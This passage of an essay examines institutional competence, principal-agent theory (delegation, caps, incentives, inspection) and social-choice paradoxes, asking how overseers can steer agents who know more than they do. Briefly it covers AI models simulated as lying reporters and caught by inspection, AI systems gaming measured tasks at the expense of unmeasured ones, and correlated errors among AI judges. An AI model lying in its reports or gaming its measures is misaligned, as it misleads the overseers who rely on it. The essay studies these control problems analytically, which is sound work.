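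The World had already made its losing mistake on move 54, when the voters followed Krush and the bulletin board, so it did not lose by ignoring its experts. Another coach had recommended a move that would have held the draw, but the team's usual way of finding good moves picked a different one. Kasparov also had some help, since he sometimes consulted other players and later admitted to reading the World's discussions.

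A crowd did better in 2025, when a team of more than 143,000 players on the website Chess.com drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world number one. The site's own account, TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, gives a total of 508,000 votes over 32 moves. That is about 16,000 votes a move, so most of the team sat out most of the game. On move five, 35% of the voters wanted a move that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of being chosen.

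Other crowds have either lost or drawn. According to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024, and Carlsen beat a Norwegian team in 2014. Carlsen also drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11. The crowds drew two of these five games and won none. The 2025 draw is hard to interpret because by then anyone with a phone could consult a program stronger than Carlsen, whether or not the rules allowed it. A crowd of mostly amateurs clearly plays far better than its average member, but there's little sign that it plays better than the best individual.

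### Teams in science

Research falls somewhere between building airliners and playing chess, because scientists can divide up the measurements but somebody has to have the idea. *The increasing dominance of teams in production of knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) compared teams with single authors across 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, counting any work with more than one author as a team's. In science and engineering, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. In the 1950s, single authors were more likely than teams to write the most heavily cited papers, but by the end of the period a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo one to receive at least 1,000 citations.

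Teams have more people who can cite their own work, but removing self-citations reduced their citation advantage by only 5 to 10% in the fields most affected. The pattern across subjects partly fits the idea that teams do better on work that can be divided. Single authors still wrote over 90% of papers in the arts and humanities, where tasks such as interpreting a poem are hard to divide. Mathematics fits less well, because the share of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57% while the teams' citation advantage shrank by about a third.

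Wuchty and his colleagues could not assign scientists to teams at random. Good scientists attract collaborators and money, and they may save their more ambitious projects for their teams. Citations measure attention as well as quality. Most importantly, nobody knows what the best member of each team would have written alone. Even so, the data make it hard to believe that the most influential science still comes mainly from people working alone.

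### Can outsiders see a better strategy?

An institution can be very good at its work and still make mistakes that other people can see. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to you, if it never makes an error you can systematically predict. For beliefs, this means you can't tell in which direction its estimates will be wrong. For actions, it means you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chose.

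Short-term share prices come close to efficiency in beliefs, because anyone who could reliably predict that a large company's shares would rise 10% in a month would buy them now and push the price up at once. No similar mechanism corrects a company's strategy. Yudkowsky notes that a share price often jumps when a company fires its chief executive, even though many investors had known for years that the executive was a mistake. They had no way to profit by correcting the error short of taking over the company. He also argues that if companies were efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear plant humans can imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

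A commenter on the AI Impacts page replies that efficiency is relative. A company may look inefficient beside a market, which draws on many more people, yet make no mistakes that the people trying to constrain it could predict. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this, since he says an ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient because she will never catch it in a mistake she can understand, even if a grandmaster with hours to think might. So the two sides disagree mainly about which observer matters. A rival executive may well see how Boeing could do better, but a retired teacher who owns fifty Boeing shares probably can't, and the company answers to shareholders like her.

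Another commenter on Arbital's entry objects that arguments about safety rarely depend on efficiency, because problems start once a system is smarter than people in some ways, even if not in every way. This seems true of institutions too. A drug company may run foolish advertisements and still know far more than its regulator about a drug's side effects.

Corporate blunders are also too easy to find in hindsight. If a thousand critics each propose a different strategy, some will be right by luck. A fair test would make the outsiders commit to their advice beforehand. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ran such a test with 17 textile companies in India in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They randomly chose plants to receive five months of free help from a consulting firm, which recommended 38 standard practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Control plants received only a one-month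 diagnosis. The practices raised productivity by 17% within a year. The owners had failed to adopt them earlier mainly because they had not heard of them or did not believe they would be profitable.

The experiment covered only 20 plants, but it is good evidence that companies can miss large and fairly obvious improvements. It also supports the commenter on AI Impacts, because an experienced outside firm spotted the improvements, rather than a lone clever observer. Nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the practices, partly because managers had left.

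Companies can also fail to use what their employees know. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous third company, where employees traded contracts whose payouts depended on future events. At all three, the markets improved on the experts' forecasts, reducing the average squared error by as much as 25%. Google's markets were too optimistic, though more experienced traders tended to bet against the bias. Yudkowsky observes that very few companies run such markets, and suggests this may be because the forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers. If so, a company can reject a better way of forming beliefs because it threatens the people in charge.

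### The market and the space shuttle

Market enthusiasts often cite the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Four main contractors had worked on the shuttle, and an official panel needed months to establish which part had failed. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, found that investors seemed to single out the right company almost immediately. Shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell by about 12% that day, while shares in the other three fell by 2 to 3%.

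But *efficient markets and challenger* (2016), a blog post, argues that Thiokol's shares may have fallen furthest because it had more to lose if the shuttle programme stopped. James Surowiecki, who made the case famous in his book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, accepted in the comments on *Crowds and market caps* (2005) that this might explain part of the gap, but pointed out that Thiokol also made airbags, salt and chemicals. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, a study, concludes that investors identified Thiokol within days as the company most likely to be affected, which is a weaker claim than that they identified the company at fault. A random guess among the four candidates would also have been right a quarter of the time.

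The market was not ahead of the best individuals. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol had warned that cold weather might stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and NASA went ahead. The company and the agency had built a spacecraft that no person could have built alone, but they made a worse decision about launching it than several of their own engineers would have made.

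### Are some groups good at everything?

Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) claimed that groups, like individuals, can be intelligent in general and not just good at particular tasks. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a general intelligence factor. Woolley and her colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor explained more than 40% of the variation in their scores. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average or highest intelligence. It was more closely related to how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

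Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed this and later work and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. For example, groups that made little effort on any task could create the appearance of one. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from sharing speaking turns evenly.

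Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) then pooled 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a general factor again, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it was not an independent check, but its sample was far larger than the critics'. Some general factor probably exists, but its causes are still disputed.

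The dispute matters less for institutions than it might seem, because the factor compares groups with one another. A group could score highly on it and still do worse than its best member. Most of the studies also used small groups of strangers who met briefly. Earlier research had found that newly formed groups were no better than individuals at detecting lies, but one study on AI Impacts' list found that groups with a history of working together were better at it than new groups. Experiments on strangers may therefore underestimate what a long-established organisation can do.

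### Better members or better rules

Well-run companies attract able people, so it is hard to tell whether a successful company owes more to its people or its procedures. Han's experiments with AI models avoid this problem. The small models' 58-point lead in the clue-card puzzle was too large to be luck (95% confidence interval 44 to 72 points).

In another of Han's tasks, several reports repeated the same wrong clue. Voting and debate didn't help, because they gave the repeated error more weight. Small models that checked each report against the original record beat the large model by 68 points. In a related test, a rule that rejected unsupported reports produced accuracy 50 points higher than one that only checked their format.

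Han also simulated reporters who might lie for private gain. Inspecting one report in ten raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, which was better than making the reporters more capable without inspecting them. When inspectors could not recognise a false report, penalties of any size had no effect, which is close to true by construction because an undetectable lie can't be punished. The simulation also assumed the dishonesty, but when Han gave real models the chance to lie, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions.

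Rules can become unnecessary as the members improve. In three other tasks, rules didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, helped Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat and helped DeepSeek V3.2 a lot. A capable enough reasoner can sort out the evidence without being told how, as long as they receive the evidence.

### A verdict on ability

Institutions can outperform any person at work that people can divide, check in pieces and fit together. This includes most large engineering projects and much of science, where no individual could match an institution by being cleverer or working harder. When a task requires someone to weigh everything in a single judgment, an institution usually does about as well as the person whose judgment it follows, who may not be the best person to follow. The evidence for this second claim is thinner and comes largely from a few chess games and some well-known corporate mistakes.

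This division of strengths is less convenient for overseers than it might seem. They mostly need to judge an institution's big decisions and can leave the detailed work to its staff, but big decisions often depend on details. Any member of Congress could have understood the yes-or-no question of whether to launch Challenger, but the right answer depended on how a rubber seal behaves in the cold.

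## How can someone steer an agent who knows more than they do?

A member of Congress deciding whether to launch Challenger would have had to rely on people who understood rubber seals better than she did. Shareholders, voters and regulators are in this position most of the time. Economists have studied it since the 1970s using small models in which one person, the principal, has the power to decide and another, the agent, has the knowledge. In these models, the principal does not lose control just because she knows less. She can do well with an agent who knows far more than she does if he wants roughly what she wants and she can enforce limits on what he does.

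### Asking for advice

Suppose a landowner needs a flood wall along a river. The right height, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 metre. Her engineer can work out θ, but she can't. A wall that is too low lets in water and one that is too high wastes money, so her loss is the squared difference between the wall's height and θ. The engineer takes the blame for floods but doesn't pay for the bricks, so he wants a wall of height θ + b. Both know b, which is 0.1 metres unless stated otherwise.

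If the landowner decides alone, her best choice is a wall of 0.5 metres. Her expected loss is then the variance of θ, 1/12 or about 0.083. Its square root is about 0.29, so she typically misses the right height by about 29 centimetres.

She could instead ask the engineer for the right height and then decide. If she believed whatever number he gave, he would add 10 centimetres. If she expected this and subtracted 10 centimetres, he would add 20, and so on. She therefore has no reason to believe any exact height he gives her.

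Vaguer advice can still be honest. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that the agent in this kind of model reveals, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose the engineer says "low" if θ is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The landowner then builds to the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. If θ is exactly 0.3, the engineer wants a wall of 0.4, which is equally far from both heights. He therefore prefers the lower wall when θ is below 0.3 and the higher wall when it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

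The adviser will be honest at each boundary only if every range is 4b longer than the one below it. When b is 0.1, ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 metres fit into one metre, but three ranges would need more than 1.2 metres. Once b reaches 0.25, even two ranges won't fit and his advice is useless.

A range of length L leaves an average squared error of L²/12, and θ falls within it with probability L. The landowner's expected loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the agent's expected loss always equals the principal's plus b², so the engineer is also worse off because the landowner can't believe him.

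More elaborate ways of communicating hardly help. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that even a neutral mediator who passes on recommendations can't reduce the principal's loss below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.030 here. When b is no more than 1/8, the two sides can do equally well without a mediator in two rounds of conversation. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, showed that randomly replacing some messages on the way can also get the loss down to the same figure. An agent gains less from slanting a message that might not arrive, so he is willing to reveal more.

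### Letting the agent choose

If the landowner instead lets the engineer build whatever he likes, he builds θ + 0.1 every time. Her loss is then 0.1², or 0.010, about a third of her loss from taking advice. Delegation uses everything the engineer knows, most of which is wasted when he only gives advice, but the result is always 10 centimetres off what she wants.

In general, the expected loss is b² under full delegation and 1/12 when the principal decides alone. Delegating is therefore better when the engineer's bias, b, is below √(1/12), or about 0.29, which is the error the principal would typically make alone. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal prefers delegating to taking advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. In the flood wall example, full delegation beats one round of advice whenever that advice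 conveys any information.

The landowner can do better still by setting a maximum height, c. The engineer chooses this maximum when θ is above c − b. The landowner then knows only that θ lies between c − b and 1, so the best height for those cases is the midpoint of that range. Setting c equal to (1 + c − b)/2 gives c = 1 − b, which is 0.9 metres here.

With this cap, the engineer builds 10 centimetres too high whenever θ is below 0.8, which adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to her loss. When θ is between 0.8 and 1, he builds 0.9, which adds about 0.0007. Her total loss is about 0.0087, or b² − (4/3)b³ in general. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Bengt Holmström with first proving, in 1977, that a cap of this kind is best in this model. Goltsman and colleagues later showed that no binding rule does better, even one that makes some decisions at random.

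| Agent's bias, b | Loss if principal decides alone | One round of advice | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the engineer's aims are close to the landowner's, the cap adds little. At a bias of 0.3 it helps a lot, because full delegation leaves her worse off than having no engineer, while capped delegation cuts her loss by a third compared with having none. At a bias of 0.5 the best cap is also 0.5, and the engineer always wants at least that much, so he builds exactly the wall she would have built without him.

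Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that letting the agent choose anything within a single range, as a simple cap does, is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Otherwise, the principal may do better to allow a few separate options and forbid everything between them.

### Limits that hold

The cap protects the principal only if the engineer can't get around it. If his bias is 0.4 and he does get around the cap, her loss rises from 0.075 to 0.160, almost twice what it would have been if she had never hired him. The principals who depend most on limits therefore lose the most when the limits fail.

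The landowner also has to keep to the arrangement. If the engineer plans a wall of 0.5, she can work out that θ is 0.4 and will be tempted to lower the wall. But if he expects her to do that, he'll plan a higher one, and they return to the problem of biased advice. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is a problem for collective control, which includes the power to reverse what an agent has done. That power may be worth having, but a principal who reverses every decision she would have made differently will lose much of the agent's knowledge.

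The example also assumes that the engineer knows θ. If surveying the river is expensive, he may not bother. He would build a wall of 0.6 metres, the average of θ plus his usual 10 centimetres, and her loss would be 0.093, more than if she decided alone. Ball and Gao show that the principal can respond by forbidding a band of decisions around the one an uninformed agent would choose. An engineer who hasn't surveyed the river must then pick a height he expects to be wrong, which gives him a reason to do the survey. They also find that, for a range of survey costs, the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because penalising the biased agent's ignorance hurts her less.

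In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) tested how people handle these choices, with 466 participants playing managers and workers. Each pair had to choose one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. Both wanted the same project in all but one of the situations, which came up 25%, 40% or 60% of the time, depending on the session.

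Managers who had to delegate set limits much as the theory recommends, allowing an average of 2.6 projects when conflict was rare and 1.7 when it was common. But when managers could choose between limited delegation and advice, they kept the decision and asked for advice in 63 to 71% of cases. In the sessions with more conflict, managers choosing between advice and delegation without limits kept the decision 85 to 94% of the time.

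This wasn't necessarily a mistake. The agent's bias in the flood wall example is constant, whereas these workers had a reason to lie only some of the time. They mostly told the truth when their interests matched the managers', but when interests conflicted, they disclosed it in at most 12% of cases. Managers earned about as much from advice as from delegation, and significantly more when conflict came up 40% of the time. When it came up 60% of the time, they would have earned more by ignoring the workers and always choosing the same project. The case for delegation is weaker when the principal doesn't know whether she and the agent disagree about a given decision.

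### Paying for results

So far the landowner has only set limits on the agent, but she could also try to change what he wants by paying him. Suppose she employs a farm manager and can't see how hard he works. The harvest depends on his effort and on luck. She pays him a salary plus a share s of the harvest. A larger share makes him work harder but exposes him to more risk, and she has to compensate him for that risk.

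In a standard version of this problem, the harvest equals effort e plus luck with variance σ², and effort costs the manager e²/2. He therefore sets e equal to s. If r measures his dislike of risk, bearing it costs him rs²σ²/2. The share that leaves the most for the two of them to divide is:

s = 1/(1 + rσ²)

If rσ² is 1, the manager should get half of each extra pound. If rainfall accounts for 80% of the variance, and the landowner uses weather records to remove its effect from the manager's pay, the variance falls to a fifth of what it was and the manager's share can rise to 83%.

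Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) set out the general rule, which economists call the informativeness principle. A signal is worth including in the contract if it provides information about the agent's effort that the result alone doesn't. The manager can't influence the rain, but a good harvest in a drought is better evidence of hard work than a good harvest in a wet year.

A principal who knows little about farming can apply the principle by reading a rain gauge, provided she knows how rain affects crops and the manager can't tamper with the gauge. She also shouldn't try to remove every difference between his aims and hers. *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* studies a principal who can pay for information but can't fully commit to leaving the decision to the agent. She could pay enough to align their interests in all circumstances, but the best contract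 always aligns them fully in some and not at all in others.

A more serious problem arises when the principal can measure only part of the job. Suppose the manager divides ten hours between this year's harvest and the condition of the soil, and the farm's value is the product of the hours spent on each. On a flat salary he has no reason to favour either task, and five hours on each gives a value of 25. If the landowner adds a bonus for the harvest, the manager might spend nine hours on the harvest and one on the soil. The harvest would look excellent, but the farm's value would fall to 9.

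Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that a flat salary can be better than a bonus even when the principal can measure some of the work accurately. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for machines in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), since training a system to do better on a measured task may make it worse at an unmeasured one.

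Goodhart's law is a broader version of this idea. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. Before the bonus, a good harvest was a fair sign of a well-kept farm because both came from the same good habits. The bonus gives the manager a reason to increase the harvest in ways unrelated to those habits.

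Some agents go further and falsify the measure. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used suspicious patterns of test answers to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's public elementary school classrooms each year. Cheating increased when more depended on the results. Most classrooms showed no sign of cheating, so the tests were still informative, but they became less reliable where officials put the most pressure on schools.

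### Deciding what the contract left open

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that contracts leave things out because the parties may not foresee every circumstance, may find it too expensive to write them all down, or may know that a court couldn't verify what happened. A party may also keep quiet about a gap because mentioning it would give away valuable information. An agent who knows more than the principal is particularly well placed to do this.

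Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that owning something means having the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't settle. They called this the residual right of control. If a landowner's contract doesn't say what should happen to a fallen tree, she can still decide, because it is her land.

Ownership also affects who is willing to invest. Suppose a baker could spend 60 on learning to use a special oven, and her new skill would bring in an extra 100. Her contract with a business partner doesn't mention this money, so they will bargain over it after she has paid for the training. If the partner owns the oven, she can't earn any of the 100 without him. An even split gives her 50, which is less than the training costs, so she won't take it. If she owns the oven, she could earn 80 without him, and splitting the other 20 brings her to 90,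 so she takes the training. But now the partner has less reason to make investments that depend on the oven.

Ownership has an advantage over a detailed contract for an ignorant principal, because she doesn't have to predict what will happen. But the right to decide doesn't give her the knowledge to decide well, which is one source of the agency costs that economists find in large companies. Learning more can also have a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model in which the agent puts less effort into finding things out if the principal has both the final say and the information to use it. She may do better to stay uninformed, because the agent can then believe that she won't interfere.

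Changing an agreement can also be expensive. If the landowner learns that the agreed plan was wrong, she may have to pay the engineer to accept a new one, and the old contract determines his bargaining position. A principal's power to change an agent's aims therefore depends partly on what she promised when she knew less.

Law and custom fill many of the remaining gaps in a contract. A gardener hired to keep a hedge low knows not to burn it down, even if the contract doesn't forbid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work largely because of this shared background, and that AI designers will have to find a way for machines to use it.

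### Checking the work

Some work is much easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while with pencil and paper, but anybody can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 years of computing time on a single processor core, and an ordinary laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second. In such cases the principal doesn't need to have the agent's skill or rely on his goodwill, because she can refuse to pay until the answer passes the check.

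Few of an institution's important decisions are easy to check. A claim that something exists, such as a crack in a wing, is easy to check because the engineer can point to it. A claim that the wing has no cracks is much harder to check, since the inspector has to search everywhere the engineer did. Claims that a plan is the best available are hard to check for the same reason. A chess player can't confirm that a move is best without examining the alternatives, which is most of the work of finding it.

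Inspecting a sample of jobs costs less than inspecting all of them. Suppose an agent gains 1,000 by cheating and an inspector checks one job in ten. A fine of more than 10,000 should deter him. If the inspector misses half the cheating in the jobs she checks, the fine has to exceed 20,000. The required fine grows as the inspector's skill falls further behind the agent's, and at some point the agent couldn't afford to pay it.

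The principal can sometimes make the agent do the checking. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the talk that Sobel and Crawford studied, which anybody can fake, with models in which agents can withhold evidence but can't lie. Suppose every seller of a used car has a certificate grading it from 1 to 10. The owner of a 10 will show it. Buyers will then assume that a hidden certificate says 9 or less, so the owner of a 9 will show hers too. This continues down the scale until only the owner of a 1 has nothing to gain by showing it, so buyers learn every grade without knowing anything about cars.

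Buyers do need to know that the certificates exist. If some cars have none, the owner of a car rated 2 can pretend that hers has none. Likewise, an overseer who doesn't know which tests a drug company has run can't infer much from its silence about a particular test.

### Making agents compete

A principal who knows less than the agents can also make them compete. Say three builders could put up the same wall at costs of 80, 90 and 100. If the landowner asks for bids, she will probably pay about 90, because the cheapest builder only has to undercut the next one. She doesn't need to know what walls cost. But if she can't judge the quality of the mortar, the lowest bid may come from the builder who uses the worst mortar, and adding more bidders could make this more likely.

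Competing advisers can help too. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to several advisers whose observations may contain small errors. The principal benefits from consulting advisers with small biases in opposite directions, such as one engineer who likes high walls and another who likes low ones, but she never learns the whole truth from them.

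Competition works badly when the agents have something in common that the principal lacks. They may have had the same training and make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, as Kohli found with panels of AI judges. They may also agree not to undercut or expose each other, which builders who bid against one another for years have many chances to do.

### Does a controller need as many moves as the thing controlled?

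The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proposed the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The law gives a general reason to doubt that simple controls can govern complicated things. Suppose that D disturbances can strike a system, the regulator has R responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Then the regulator can't reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. With 100 disturbances and five responses, there will be at least 20 outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the regulator would need 100 responses.

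If a company can do thousands of things and its overseers can only approve, fine or close it, Ashby's law seems to imply that they can't control it. One reply is that they don't have to control everything it does. The landowner may care only whether her field stays dry. A one-metre wall keeps it dry at every river level in the example, so one response handles every disturbance. This doesn't break the law, which assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. Here, many lead to the same outcome.

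Such crude control can lead to large losses. If the landowner always builds to one metre, her expected loss in the original example is 1/3, four times what it would be if she built to 0.5 metres without asking anybody. She guarantees one outcome but does badly on other things she cares about, such as the cost.

A better reply is that the agent can supply most of the variety. The engineer chooses a different wall for every value of θ, while the landowner contributes only one number, 0.9. Her loss is close to zero because he wants nearly what she wants. When his bias reaches 0.5, that single number no longer helps her. Ashby's law therefore seems to hold when a principal must secure an outcome against an agent who opposes her, but it seems to limit her much less when she can leave the details to an agent who roughly shares her aims.

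### What the principal has to know

The landowner in the example doesn't know θ, but she knows other things, including the engineer's bias. Suppose instead she knows only that his bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. If she were sure it was 0.25, the average of the two, full delegation would be better than deciding alone. But with this uncertainty, full delegation gives her an expected loss of (0.01 + 0.16)/2, or 0.085, which is slightly worse than deciding alone. A cap still helps, and the best one, at about 0.71 metres, reduces her expected loss to 0.047. She can therefore cope with some doubt about the engineer's motives, but only by giving an engineer who may well be trustworthy less freedom than he deserves.

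She also has to put the cap in roughly the right place, because when the agent's aims are close to hers, a cap that is much too strict is worse for her than no cap. With a bias of 0.1, a cap of 0.8 instead of 0.9 gives her a loss of 0.010, the same as having no cap. With a cap of 0.6, the loss is 0.027, nearly three times as much.

Above all, she knows which actions are possible. The engineer can only build a wall of some height, and they both understand what 0.9 metres means. Suppose he also knows how to divert the river, which would protect her field but flood her neighbour's. A cap on the height of walls wouldn't stop him. She could forbid everything except walls, which would prevent the diversion but also rule out any new method that was better than a wall. If she forbade only the harmful methods she could think of, he could still use a harmful method she hadn't thought of.

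Knowing the agent's possible actions is a stronger assumption than knowing the agent's bias, because the principal can't assign a probability to a method she has never thought of. It is also less realistic for institutions, whose staff constantly invent new products and procedures, and it would be least realistic for agents far more capable than their principals. Ownership relies on this assumption least of the tools above, since an owner can forbid a method when she first hears about it, provided she hears about it in time.

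In the models, the landowner also has a single, fixed aim: she wants a wall of height θ. But the principal of a large company or a state is a group of people with different aims.

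## Can a group form a consistent will to steer by?

A group may have no consistent aim even when every member has one. The results of its votes on different questions may contradict one another, and an agent given contradictory instructions can follow whichever he prefers.

### Three directors and a project

Suppose three directors agree that a project should go ahead only if it is both safe and profitable. They vote as follows.

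| | Safe? | Profitable? | Go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director has reasoned correctly, but the board now holds that the project is safe, that it is profitable and that it should not go ahead. A manager who asks what to change will get no useful answer, because one majority thinks the project is safe enough and another thinks it is profitable enough.

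List and Pettit (2002) call this a discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where two of three judges can find that a contract existed, two can find that the defendant's behaviour would have broken it, and only one can find him liable. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each rejects a different one of the three reasons for buying it. Majorities therefore agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, yet all three vote against buying it.

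The questions can come up at different meetings. A party's members could vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then refuse in September to cut anything else.

### Why a better voting rule won't help

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They set three conditions for a rule that turns members' judgments into group judgments. Under universal domain, the rule must work for any combination of views, as long as each member's views are rational. Under anonymity, the result must not depend on which member holds which view. Under systematicity, the rule must treat all propositions alike, so if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group must accept both or neither.

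No rule that meets these conditions can guarantee group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgments are complete if, for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation; consistent if the group never accepts both; and deductively closed if the group accepts whatever follows from its other judgments. The theorem applies to any group of two or more that has to judge two separate propositions and whether both are true.

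The three directors show why. Two accept "safe", two accept "profitable" and two accept "not both". Since the rule can't depend on who the supporters are or what the proposition is, the board must accept all three propositions or none of them. All three together are contradictory. If the board accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that the project is both safe and profitable. That implies the project is safe, which the board declined to accept.

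Majority voting by an odd number of people meets all three conditions. A group that wants complete and consistent views must therefore sometimes overrule its majority.

### What consistency costs

Systematicity is the easiest condition to give up. The board could vote only on whether the project is safe and whether it is profitable, and let those two results determine the decision. The project would then go ahead against the wishes of two of the three directors, and the employees, using the same method, would buy a device that none of them wanted to buy. Members may also disagree about which questions should come first. A director who is sure the project is a bad idea may treat that as a reason to doubt the safety report.

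Alternatively, the board could vote only on whether to go ahead. This respects the majority's decision but leaves the board without an agreed reason for it, so managers can't tell how to treat the next project.

A third option is to require a larger majority. A board with three questions to settle could require more than two thirds of the directors to support an answer before accepting it. Fewer than a third then dissent from each accepted answer, so at least one director must agree with all of them. Because that director's views are consistent, the board's are too. With ten questions, the threshold rises to more than 90%. But many questions then get no answer, and the three directors in the example would settle nothing. Supermajority rules also favour the status quo (Miller 2015, *Complexities of Majority Voting*), which suits anyone who benefits from leaving things alone.

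Members can also let a smaller body keep the group consistent. List and Pettit say company directors implicitly have this authority, subject to a revolt by shareholders, who may disagree about what the company is for. This makes members less equal, because some people's judgments count for more than others'. A duty to give reasons and a right of appeal can partly make up for this. If a court has to explain which contract existed and how the defendant broke it, an outsider can at least check whether the verdict follows from the reasons. But a court with several judges faces the same dilemma when it writes its explanation.

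Finally, discussion might bring members' views closer together. They can still disagree, as long as they can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. If their number is odd, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's views are the same as that person's. The three directors can't be lined up this way, so at least one of them would have to change their mind.

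### Going round in circles

A group that has to rank options faces a similar problem. In *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, Ingham (2013) imagines a country that must choose between escalating a war, ending it and carrying on as before. Its citizens fall into three groups, and any two groups make a majority.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing group | Escalate | End | Carry on |
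| Doves | End | Carry on | Escalate |
| Centrists | Carry on | Escalate | End |

One majority prefers escalating the war to ending it, another prefers ending it to carrying on, and a third majority prefers carrying on to escalating. Whatever the government does, most citizens would have preferred another option. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also discovered these cycles. There is no Condorcet winner here, meaning an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote.

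Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that other ways of combining rankings also have problems. Suppose a rule must turn any possible set of individual rankings of at least three options into a group ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must also depend only on how members rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever anyone else wants. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes later proofs that the theorem formally generalises Condorcet's discovery.

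A points system shows what can happen when a voting rule lacks independence. Suppose voters give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three voters rank A first, B second and C last, while two rank B first, C second and A last. B wins with seven points to A's six. If C withdraws, A beats B by three votes to two, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order. Someone who can add a hopeless candidate to the ballot can therefore sometimes change who wins.

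### Whoever orders the votes

Cycles also give power to whoever decides what a group votes on and when. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four policies and three voters. Suppose the voters are a council committee deciding what to do with a park.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Car park | Market | Library |
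| Ben | Market | Library | Park | Car park |
| Cleo | Library | Park | Car park | Market |

The chair, who has no vote, wants a car park. She first proposes replacing the park with a library, and Ben and Cleo vote in favour. She then proposes a market instead of the library, and Ana and Ben vote in favour. Finally, she proposes a car park instead of the market, and Ana and Cleo vote in favour. The chair gets her car park through three majority votes, even though all three members would rather have kept the park.

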